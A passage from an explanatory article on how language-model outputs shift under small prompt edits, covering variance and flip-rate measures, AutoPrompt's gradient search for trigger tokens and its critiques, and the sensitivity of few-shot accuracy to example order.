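# Prompt sensitivity of language models: AutoPrompt, prompt order and other small edits

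## How a prompt determines an answer, and how sensitivity is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, worked examples, the question, punctuation and line breaks. Prompt sensitivity means that the model's answers change when someone rewords, reorders or reformats the prompt without changing what it asks. Research on the subject developed in 2020 and 2021 with AutoPrompt, a search procedure that produced ungrammatical prompts, and with experiments that shuffled the worked examples in a prompt.

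In practice, prompt sensitivity is mostly a concern for testing. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and often report one score from one prompt. If an equally reasonable prompt would have produced a different score, a ranking of two models may partly reflect which model the prompt happened to suit.

### From text to tokens to an answer

A language model processes text as a sequence of numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number from a fixed vocabulary. "The" and "the" usually have different numbers. A misspelled word tends to break into several uncommon fragments, and a doubled space can add a token and shift every later token by one position. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software library of such edits, says they all work by changing the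 token sequence while the text looks the same to a person. However, some tokenizers convert text to lowercase before cutting it, so a change of case never reaches the model.

Apart from such cases, an edited prompt is a different input, even if the edit seems trivial to a human reader. Nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees the same output. Training pushes a model towards similar outputs for sentences that mean the same thing, because similar text tends to follow them, but this learned tendency can be weak for some prompts.

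The models in this literature come in two types. An autoregressive model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, predicts the next token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product of such predictions:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

An autoregressive model adds each token of its answer to the input for the next one, so an edit that changes the first word of an answer can change everything after it. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT (2018), instead fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The two types need prompts of different shapes. To find out whether a restaurant review is favourable, a researcher might give a masked model the prompt "The soup was cold. All in all, a ___ meal" and an autoregressive model the prompt "Review: The soup was cold. Verdict:". The survey *Pre-train, Prompt,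 and Predict* (2021) calls the first shape a cloze prompt and the second a prefix prompt.

The researcher must then use the model's probabilities to get an answer and judge whether it is correct. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the listed answers (such as "great" and "terrible") and takes the most probable one. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model write an answer, then grade the text by matching it against the correct answer or by asking another model whether the two mean the same thing. The choice of grading method can affect how sensitive a model appears.

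In both prompts about the soup, the review changes but the words around it stay the same. That fixed text and layout is the template, and the same template can be used for many questions. Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples that show the task; a prompt with several is a few-shot prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) assemble their prompts in a typical way: an instruction, then the demonstrations, then the new question with its answer field empty, all in the same format. With five demonstrations, changing a colon to a dash in the template therefore changes the prompt in six places, which is one reason a "single" formatting edit may change the input more than the term suggests.

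In this literature, a meaning-preserving edit is roughly one that a competent reader would say leaves the request the same. Researchers need a test that is easier to apply. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt loses no information needed to reach it. This test is looser, because adding an instruction to answer in the voice of a pirate doesn't change the correct answer to "What is the capital of France?", yet few readers would call it the same request. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for paraphrases: a language model must judge that both versions ask for exactly the same information, and a second model must find that each version implies the other. Some of the sensitivity a study reports may come from rewordings that changed the question, and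 how much depends on how strict this check is.

### Sampling noise and prompt effects

The same prompt can also give different answers when it is run again. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. If the model gives token i a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature T is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

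Sampling noise alone can look like prompt sensitivity. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the same prompt is run twice, one run will be right and the other wrong on 32 questions on average (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 100). A researcher who ran a prompt and a reworded version once each would see about as many changes even if the rewording had no effect, and might blame the rewording.

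More sampling helps. If a researcher averages M sampled answers per question, the variance that appears among template scores is

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance among templates} + \frac{\text{sampling variance}}{M}$$

which is the split that *p1* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, uses to estimate how much system prompts really differ. (A system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes a user's message.) With M = 1 and no repeated runs, there is no way to tell the two terms apart. Romanou and colleagues work from a single run of each prompt, and they accordingly treat their figure for prompt-related variance as an upper limit wherever the model samples its answers.

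Another design measures each source of variation in a separate experiment. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of survey-style questions about values, has the model answer one fixed prompt under ten random seeds, and then thirty wordings of it at temperature zero. The standard deviation of the first set of answers estimates sampling noise, and that of the second estimates sensitivity to wording. The two estimates are not quite comparable because the experiments use different temperatures. Repeating every wording several times at one temperature would avoid this problem but require more runs.

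Setting the temperature to zero is a common shortcut that removes the random draw but does not make the model any more certain, as Messing (2026) notes about greedy decoding generally in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.51 and answer B 0.49, and a new comma reverses the two figures. At temperature zero the answer changes every time, even though the mix of answers under sampling would barely move. Greedy decoding can also hide a large effect, such as an edit that cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, because the right answer is still the most likely one. A flip at temperature zero therefore shows that the edit changed the output, but gives little information about how far the probabilities moved.

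### Measures over templates

Most measures of sensitivity start from a table with a row for each prompt template and a column for each question. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) write its entries as $Y_{ij}$, which is 1 if the model answers question j correctly under template i and 0 otherwise. The average of row i is the accuracy $S_i$ of template i.

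Performance spread is the best of these accuracies minus the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i S_i - \min_i S_i$$

The spread between the best and worst templates shows how much the choice of template could lower a user's score, but it ignores the templates in between. The standard deviation uses all of them. If nine of ten templates score 80% and one scores 50%, the spread is 30 points and the standard deviation is 9. If five score 65% and five score 95%, the spread is still 30 points, but the standard deviation is 15. Polo and colleagues prefer to report the distribution itself, with the median for typical performance and the 5% quantile for what a user with little skill at prompting might get.

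Sometimes the absolute score matters less than who wins. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, rank K models under each template and compare every pair of rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of places by which model k moves between the two rankings. They then average ρ over all pairs of templates. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. With four models, a swap between first and second place already brings ρ down to 0.8, so a study of few models yields a coarse figure, and two models with nearly equal scores can trade places over a handful of questions. The calculation also works the other way round: rank the templates by their scores under one model, rank them again under another, and correlate. A low value there means that a template which suits one model is a poor guide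 to what suits the next.

### Flips that cancel

None of these figures shows what happens to individual questions. Suppose templates A and B each yield 80 correct answers out of 100, divided as follows:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong under A | 10 | 10 |

Mean accuracy does not change, the spread and standard deviation are both zero, and any ranking against other models stays the same. Yet the answers to 20 of the 100 questions change between right and wrong, and each such change is an answer flip. For someone who asks one question and acts on the answer, these flips matter more than mean accuracy.

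The flip rate from the same table depends on which questions are in the denominator. It is 20% over all questions, 12.5% over the 80 that are right under A (10 turn wrong), and 50% over the 20 that are wrong under A (10 turn right). Faghih and colleagues report the two directions separately, and they compare the original wording with the majority verdict over a set of paraphrases rather than with one other prompt. They also count the questions that the model gets right under at least one wording (90 here) and under every wording (70), and use the difference between the two counts as a measure of unreliability.

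Romanou and colleagues measure prompt sensitivity as the share of the variance in scores that comes from prompt choice. In the example, the total variance of the right-or-wrong scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Across prompts, the scores on each flipped question have a variance of 0.25 and those on the other 80 have none, so the average variance within a question is 0.05. Prompt choice thus accounts for 0.05/0.16, or 31%, of the total variance, and stable differences in difficulty between questions account for the rest. Such a percentage is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy.

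With more than two templates, one can count the questions on which any two templates disagree, or average the disagreement over all pairs of templates, as the index in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does. As templates are added, the count can rise but never fall, while the average can do either. A low flip rate on any of these measures is not evidence of a good model, because a question on which the model always gives the same wrong answer never flips. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) makes this point in a study of multiple-choice tests.

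### Why the best-minus-worst figure grows

Adding a template to a study can widen the spread between the highest and lowest scores or leave it unchanged, but it cannot narrow it. Sclar and colleagues therefore describe the spread over ten sampled formats as a lower bound on the spread over all plausible formats. For the same reason, a spread over ten templates in one paper is not comparable with a spread over a hundred in another, even for the same model and questions.

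Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose every template has the same long-run accuracy and any two disagree on 20 questions in 100, as A and B do, with chance deciding which template gets each of those questions right. A single template's score then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Under a normal approximation, chance alone produces an expected gap of 3.6 points between the best and worst of two templates, 9.7 points for ten templates and about 14 for fifty. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the expected gap for ten templates falls to about 3 points.

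Even when a model runs at temperature zero and every answer is repeatable, chance still enters through the choice of benchmark questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. A ten-point gap between templates can be real on one set of 100 questions and still vanish on the next 100. To check, a researcher can pick the best and worst templates on half of the questions and measure the gap between them on the other half.

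McNemar's test compares two templates more directly. Because both templates face the same questions, only the flips, the questions that exactly one template gets right, show which is better. The test measures whether the flips favor one template more than a fair coin would. A split of ten to ten favors neither. If the same 20 flips had divided 15 to 5, accuracy would have differed by ten points, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. That figure applies only to a pair chosen in advance. If a researcher tries fifty templates and then tests the best against the worst, chance alone is more likely to produce a split that uneven.

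More questions do not remove the dependence on wording, however. With terms for temperature and for the choice of model left out, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score over N questions, V templates and R repeated runs reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{template}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

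The second term contains no N, so even a million questions under a single template would not reduce it. The usual error bar, which researchers compute from the number of questions alone, would shrink towards zero even though another template might have produced a different score. The flips between A and B belong to the third term, where a template helps on some questions and hurts on others. That term's effect on the average shrinks as questions are added, but it still affects the individual answers users get.

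## AutoPrompt: ungrammatical prompts found by search

In 2019 researchers began using fill-in-the-blank sentences to measure how many facts a language model had absorbed in training. The best-known test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). Its largest part contains 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, sorted into 41 relations such as "place of birth". Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Dante to Florence. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, such as "[X] was born in ___", and replaced [X] with each subject. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the correct object a higher probability than any other token in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000. The share of facts counted as known is the model's precision-at-1.

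The base version of BERT scored 31.1%. Always naming the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

Using a single template per relation is a weakness of LAMA, as Petroni and colleagues acknowledged. They had found that some wordings worked better than others for some relations, and they argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different wording might bring out a fact that the template missed.

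In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound by finding better prompts. They collected phrases that connect known subjects and objects in Wikipedia, and they made paraphrases by translating templates into German and back. For each relation, they kept the candidate with the highest accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata facts. The resulting collection, LPAQA, raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% with one prompt per relation, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts.

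Some of the edits behind these gains were tiny. Changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" added 23.2 points on that relation, and changing "was created in" to "was made in" added 10.8 on another. Of the edits in this early work, these come closest to preserving meaning, and they show that one preposition can determine whether a model appears to know what position a footballer plays.

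Jiang and colleagues also reported a stricter score that gives every distinct answer equal weight, so a prompt gains little by favoring a common one. The prompts that had raised BERT-base by three points left its stricter score unchanged at 22.8%. The weighted combination still helped, but by less, raising the score to 26.6%.

### How the search works

Jiang and colleagues had also tried to search for prompts directly, using the model's gradients, but gave up because the search was unstable and often produced unnatural English. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) made such a search work and accepted the unnatural English. They adapted their method from universal triggers, short token sequences that Wallace and colleagues (2019) had added to every input to attack language models.

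AutoPrompt starts from a template with empty slots. For film reviews the template is the review, then a few trigger tokens, then the blank:

{review} T₁ T₂ … Tₘ ___.

The trigger tokens are the same for every review. The search changes only these tokens, not the model's weights. It needs labeled examples (the "search data"), which here are reviews already marked positive or negative.

The model fills the blank with a word, so the researcher has to decide which words count as "positive". AutoPrompt uses a set of label tokens $V_y$ for each label y and adds up their probabilities:

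$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x)$$

Shin and colleagues also chose these words automatically. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the blank, then picked the vocabulary words that the classifier scored highest for each label. One set for BERT included "extraordinary" and "partnership" for the positive label, and "worse", "persisted" and "unconstitutional" for the negative label. If BERT assigns "extraordinary" a probability of 0.04 in the blank and "partnership" 0.01, those two words contribute 0.05 to the positive label.

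The trigger slots initially hold blanks. The search then improves them one at a time. Testing every possible replacement exactly would take one run of the model per vocabulary entry, and BERT has about 30,000. AutoPrompt gets a cheap estimate instead. Inside the model each token is a vector, its embedding, and a single backward pass gives the gradient g, which describes how the log-probability of the correct label responds to small changes in the embedding at that slot. Replacing the old token with a new one therefore changes the log-probability by roughly

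$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

The term $e_{\text{old}} \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates only requires $e_{\text{new}} \cdot g$.

A case with two-dimensional embeddings is small enough to do by hand (BERT-base uses 768 dimensions). Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the current token has the embedding (1, 0), which gives a dot product of 0.5. Three candidates then compare as follows:

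| Candidate | Embedding | Dot product with (0.5, −1) | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dialogue" | (1, −1) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | +1.0 |
| "film" | (2, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | +0.5 |
| "the" | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | −2.0 |

If the search keeps the top two candidates, it keeps "dialogue" and "film" and drops "the". The estimate is linear, and replacing one token with another is often too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate. So AutoPrompt runs the model with each remaining candidate in place and computes the true probability of the correct labels on a new batch of examples. If "film" raises the log-probability by 0.4 and "dialogue" by only 0.2, "film" gets the slot. Shin and colleagues kept between 10 and 100 candidates, depending on the task.

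After each round, the search also tests the prompt on development data, which consists of labeled examples that it does not use to choose tokens. It returns the prompt that did best on this data, and the researchers score that prompt on a separate test set. The search never checks whether the prompt is grammatical or means anything.

### Scores on film reviews

On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the best prompt for RoBERTa (a masked model like BERT, trained on more text) was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and the blank. Shin and colleagues compared the searched prompts with one they had written themselves, "this movie was ___", with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the possible answers:

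| Model | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% |

BERT's gain of 19 points is large. A user who saw only the first column would conclude that BERT can barely tell a good review from a bad one. The table is weaker evidence that nonsense works better than English, because the handwritten prompt had only one answer token for each label, while the search could use up to five. In a separate test, Shin and colleagues found that going from one answer token per label to three raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's whole gain in the table is 6.2 points, so much of it may come from the extra answer tokens rather than the wording of the prompt.

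The search also got more effort than the manual prompt. It tried 24 combinations of settings over two days on eight graphics processors, while the manual prompt was a single attempt. A person who wrote 24 prompts and kept the one that did best on development data would probably have beaten "this movie was" too.

The searched prompts also did well on one test of inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. On a version of that test with equal numbers of each answer, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On two other datasets, one of paraphrases and one of entailment, neither handwritten nor searched prompts did much better than chance.

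Shin and colleagues compared AutoPrompt with fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights on the task, using only 10, 100 or 1,000 labeled examples. The conference version of this comparison contained a bug, which they later corrected. In the corrected figure, fine-tuning does better on film reviews, while on inference AutoPrompt roughly matches fine-tuned BERT and beats fine-tuned RoBERTa. They still claim in the corrected paper's introduction that AutoPrompt has higher average and worst-case accuracy than fine-tuning when data are scarce, without limiting the claim to inference.

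### Scores on facts

For LAMA, the search found one set of five or seven trigger tokens per relation, using up to 1,000 facts outside the test set. BERT-base reached a precision-at-1 of 43.3% with these prompts, compared with 31.1% with the handwritten templates and 34.1% with the best single prompts in LPAQA. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

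Results varied widely between relations. For musical genre, precision was 0.75% with the handwritten template "[X] plays ___ music" and 55.42% with the searched prompt "[X] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___". For place of birth, the searched prompt did slightly worse than the handwritten one (19.92% against 21.08%). For "[X] is the capital of ___", searching for a prompt lowered precision from 73.93% to 40.17%.

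That last drop is probably too large. When Zhong, Friedman and Chen re-ran the published prompts in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), they got 56.2% for the same relation and 42.2% overall. They suspected that the two groups had used different vocabularies. On another selection of facts in the AutoPrompt paper, the score for capitals falls from 81.11% to 63.33%, also a drop of about 18 points. The handwritten sentence scores higher in all three comparisons.

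Shin and colleagues also tested where the right answers come from. They put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, so that the model could copy the answer, and BERT with AutoPrompt scored 90.73%. They then falsified the sentences by replacing each object with a random other one, so that the actor Ryo Kase, for instance, was born in Yorkshire instead of Yokohama, and searched for new prompts on the falsified data. The score fell to 56.43%. A supervised system built to extract facts from text scored about the same with the original sentences (57.95%) as with the falsified ones (58.81%).

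If BERT had been taking the answer from the text it was given, the swap should have lowered its accuracy only slightly. Shin and colleagues inferred that much of its accuracy came from what it had learned before the test. That seems right, but BERT could have learned where Ryo Kase was born or just that Japanese names go with Japanese cities. Random swaps break both the fact and the pattern, so they can't show which one BERT relied on.

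### Does a good prompt give a lower bound on knowledge?

The lower-bound argument assumes that the prompt contains no information about the answers. Every correct answer must then come from the model, so the best score any prompt achieves is a minimum for the factual knowledge stored in the model. The assumption is plausible for a handwritten prompt such as "[X] was born in ___", but a search that adjusts five tokens to fit 1,000 labeled facts might put information about the answers into the prompt.

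Shin and colleagues saw part of this risk. They did not allow triggers to include proper nouns or any token that appeared as an answer in the search data. They also kept test facts out of the search data. These precautions would be enough if facts were independent of one another, since learning that Dante was born in Florence does not help predict where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues showed that the facts in LAMA are not independent in this way. They used the AutoPrompt search data to fit a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers. Without a language model, the classifier got 24.6% of LAMA right. It reached 62.0% on manufacturers, because product names such as "Chevrolet Impala" can include the manufacturer's name, and 59.6% on membership of organizations, where it apparently learned to answer "FIFA" for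 any name containing "football".

To test whether a prompt can exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's weights with random numbers and searched for prompts again. A random network contains no facts, so every correct answer must come from the search data. AutoPrompt got 0% in this control. Their own method, OptiPrompt, works like AutoPrompt but fills the slots with arbitrary vectors instead of vocabulary tokens, which makes the prompt easier to optimize. It got about 20% in the same control, on a comparable set of facts.

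AutoPrompt scored zero on a random network, but it could still exploit patterns in the search data when used on a trained model. A trained model is easier to search because its parts already respond to words in useful ways. Zhong and colleagues found that AutoPrompt does exploit such patterns. For six relations, its prompt made the trained BERT give the most common answer in the search data more than 95% of the time. The prompt for positions held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", produced "bishop" for every subject.

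The musical-genre prompt is one of the six, and its answer is "jazz". When Zhong and colleagues trained a randomly initialized BERT on the search data, it scored 55.4% on this relation, and all of its correct answers were "jazz". AutoPrompt raised the score from 0.75% to 55.42%, which is almost exactly what a program would score by answering "jazz" every time.

To see how much of the overall gain remains on harder facts, they split LAMA in two. The easy part contains the 10,546 facts that naive Bayes or one of two randomized BERT models could predict after training on the search data, and the hard part contains the other 23,493.

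| Prompts | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts and 2.4 on hard ones. On hard musical-genre facts it scores 0.3%, the same as the handwritten template. The result for capitals fits this account, because each country has its own capital, so there is no common answer to exploit, and 232 of the 233 facts are hard. Zhong and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation for capitals, that few prompts bring out this relation and a search is unlikely to find them.

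Even with this split, some gains on easy facts may reflect real knowledge, since BERT may well know many facts that are also easy to guess. Zhong and colleagues also point out that some hard facts may still follow patterns. Consistent with the original argument, a few handwritten templates did hide knowledge. For country of citizenship, "[X] is ___ citizen" scored 0%, partly because BERT answered with adjectives, such as "Danish" for Jens Evensen, when the expected answer was "Norway". AutoPrompt's "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing" scored 43.1% on the hard facts of that relation.

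In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) challenged handwritten prompts as well. They built a second test with the same 41 relations, but made every answer equally common within its relation. With the handwritten templates, BERT-large's precision fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. The distribution of its answers hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers still covered 52% of the questions in each relation, although the five most common correct answers now covered about 8%.

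Next they blanked out the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's answers to this prompt correlated above 0.6 with its answers to the full prompt. This suggests that much of what looks like recall is a guess based on the template, with the subject only adjusting it.

They also compared the guesses each kind of prompt produced without a subject with the distribution of answers in LAMA. The closer the match, the higher the prompt scored. For example, on the relation for where someone worked, "[X] used to work in ___" scored 11.01%, while "[X] was born in ___" scored 40.25%, even though it is about birthplace.

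The fall to 16.47% probably overstates how much BERT guesses, though. A test with evenly spread answers contains more rare ones, and Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT does better on objects that its training text mentions often. Some of the drop may therefore come from facts that BERT never learned. The subject-free test avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence of guessing.

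These results show that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model knows more. If a prompt does better on facts that nobody could guess from the search data, that is still evidence that the model stored them. Drawing that conclusion requires a control, such as a random network or a classifier fitted to the same data, and Shin and colleagues had no control of this kind.

Later work also holds that one prompt reveals too little about which facts a model holds. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many prompts for each fact and concluded that models hold more facts than even the best single template brings out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in some context, such as the source text cut off just before the answer, and as known only if the model recalls it regardless of the phrasing or direction of the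 question.

By those definitions, a fact that BERT produces only after "m³ badminton pieces" is at most encoded. The distinction also explains why, in LPAQA, BERT-base scores 52.6% when a fact counts if any candidate prompt recovers it, but only 34.1% with the best single prompts. The higher figure is closer to a count of encoded facts, but lucky guesses also raise it, because each additional prompt gives the model another chance to guess.

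*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related problem in multiple-choice tests. It paraphrased only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The paper reports similar behavior in frontier models. The science in the questions had not changed, so part of the original score must have come from the wording.

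### Using the prompts on other models

A searched prompt that expressed the relation in a general way should also work on models other than the one used in the search. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, using 15 models and a version of LAMA restricted to shared vocabulary. Prompts found on BERT-base scored 50.09% on that model and 47.01% on BERT-large, which has the same design and training text, but 32.31% on RoBERTa-base and 4.70% on the smallest GPT-2. Their average over all 15 models was 26.87%, about the same as the 26.91% from always naming the most common answer.

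AutoPrompt's search worked poorly on autoregressive models. On the largest GPT-2, it found prompts that scored 15.42%, less than the 21.31% for LPAQA's ordinary sentences. OptiPrompt got 47.76% from the same model. The low AutoPrompt score therefore reflects a weakness in the search more than in GPT-2, and comparing BERT with GPT-2 on AutoPrompt scores alone would have given a badly wrong estimate of the difference between them.

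Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried using one model to generate candidate tokens and another to select among them. The average rose to 29.48% when BERT-base generated the candidates and T5-large (a model that turns one text into another) selected among them. Another pairing did worse than either of its models alone, so mixing models does not always help. The prompts that transferred best contained more real English words and depended less on word order.

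A smaller comparison had a similar result. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022) searched for prompts on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tested them on GPT-3. AutoPrompt's strings did only slightly better than no prompt. A rival method that produced fairly fluent text did better, and its lead over AutoPrompt was wider on larger models. A prompt found by search is therefore mostly fitted to one model, and a high score with it is poor evidence of how another model will behave.

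### Why models respond to unnatural text

Searched prompts are mostly unnecessary in practice now that models follow plain instructions, although researchers later used the same kind of search adversarially, for example to get past safety filters. It is still unclear why a string of nonsense can steer a model at all. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation by analysing the parts of such strings.

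The experiments mainly used Pythia-6.9B, an open autoregressive model. For each of 208 sentence fragments from Wikipedia, a gradient search found ten tokens that made the model write exactly the same continuation as the fragment did. In one pair, the natural prompt ends with a critic's name, the words "of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark. The prompt found by the search is mostly gibberish, but it contains the word "critics" and also ends with an opening quotation mark. Both prompts lead the model to write that the film is a mess but worth seeing.

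The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time and kept each deletion that left the continuation unchanged. This shortened 73% of the searched prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens out of ten. The deleted tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten slots. The researchers could almost never delete the last token. Most neighboring tokens inside the searched prompts never occur together in Pythia's training text, but the last token and the first word of the continuation occur together about as often as neighbors in ordinary writing.

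Then they tried 10,000 common alternatives for each remaining token. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that changed nothing. Some served as filler and had hundreds of such substitutes, with no meaning in common. Others worked as keywords and had only a few, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

The prompts that AutoPrompt found for BERT look much the same, although BERT is a masked model that this experiment did not include. They read as gibberish, but the parts that matter are often English words. The prompt for place of death ends in "photographic studio in" and the one for software developers ends in "arcade branding by", so both have an ordinary preposition right before the blank. The genre prompt contains "genre" and "orchestra".

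The experiment is limited in reach because it includes only the 208 prompts for which the search succeeded, and because its models are small by current standards (the largest has 12 billion parameters). It also compares only outputs. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) looked inside the models and found that searched and natural prompts often activate different pathways through the layers, even when they serve the same task.

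Some of the same deletions still affected natural sentences, though not all deletions did. One Wikipedia fragment ends "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and Pythia continues it with "of which would come from the Treasury". Deleting "the Government for" makes the sentence ungrammatical but does not change the continuation. An edit's effect therefore depends heavily on which token it changes. In an autoregressive model, the tokens just before the answer, which in many templates are a colon and a space, have the most influence.

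## The order of solved examples in a prompt

The order of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt determines which one comes just before the new question, an influential position. Reordering is one of the clearest meaning-preserving edits because it leaves every example intact. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters two labeled film reviews, a negative one followed by a positive one. The model then classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. With the same two examples in reverse order, it got 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

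### All 24 orders of four reviews

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 possible orders of four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave an accuracy of over 85% and others about 50%. With a good order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 passed 90%, close to what models achieve after training on more than 60,000 labeled reviews.

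An order that suited one model often failed on another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5B GPT-2 (B for billion parameters) and 51.6% on the 0.8B version. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy under each model. The rank correlation between the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, so an order's rank on the smaller model was almost useless for predicting its rank on the larger one. Noise probably explains part of this low correlation. The 175B model scores nearly the same in every order on SST-2, and the test used only 256 reviews, so a single review can change an order's rank.

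They then looked only at the sequence of labels, not the content of the reviews. Two positive and two negative examples allow six sequences, such as negative, negative, positive, positive. The rankings of these sequences also varied between models with no visible pattern, so a rule such as "always end with a positive example" would not work in general. Adding more examples made the GPT-2 models more accurate, but the variation between orders stayed high and sometimes grew.

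### Larger models

The main experiment covered eleven classification datasets, with five random sets of demonstrations for each and 24 orders of each set. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets, for SST-2 and for Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones:

| Model | SST-2 | Subj |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) |
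| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) |

Increasing model size reduced the variation, but unevenly across tasks. The largest model hardly varied on film reviews, but its deviation on Subj was still 7.3 points. The small deviations of the 0.1B and 2.7B models on Subj do not show that they are robust, because both score about 50% there, which is close to guessing, and a bad order cannot lower their accuracy much further. The variation seems to be largest when a model can do a task, but not reliably.

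Lu and colleagues collected less data for the 175B model than for the others. To save money, they ran it on only two sets of demonstrations with 12 orders each, so they may have missed its best and worst orders. The deviations in the table reflect changes in both the set of demonstrations and their order, so they do not measure order sensitivity alone.

### Why bad orders fail

With most of the failing prompts, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Half of the reviews are positive, so a model that always answers "positive" scores 50%, which explains why accuracy with the bad orders is near chance.

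Such a model may still be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "positive" for reviews that followed one prompt, and the probabilities were too high for both kinds of review. The usual rule calls a review positive if the probability is above 0.5, so it produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 0.68, the same model and prompt reached 94% accuracy.

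They traced this kind of shift to three biases:

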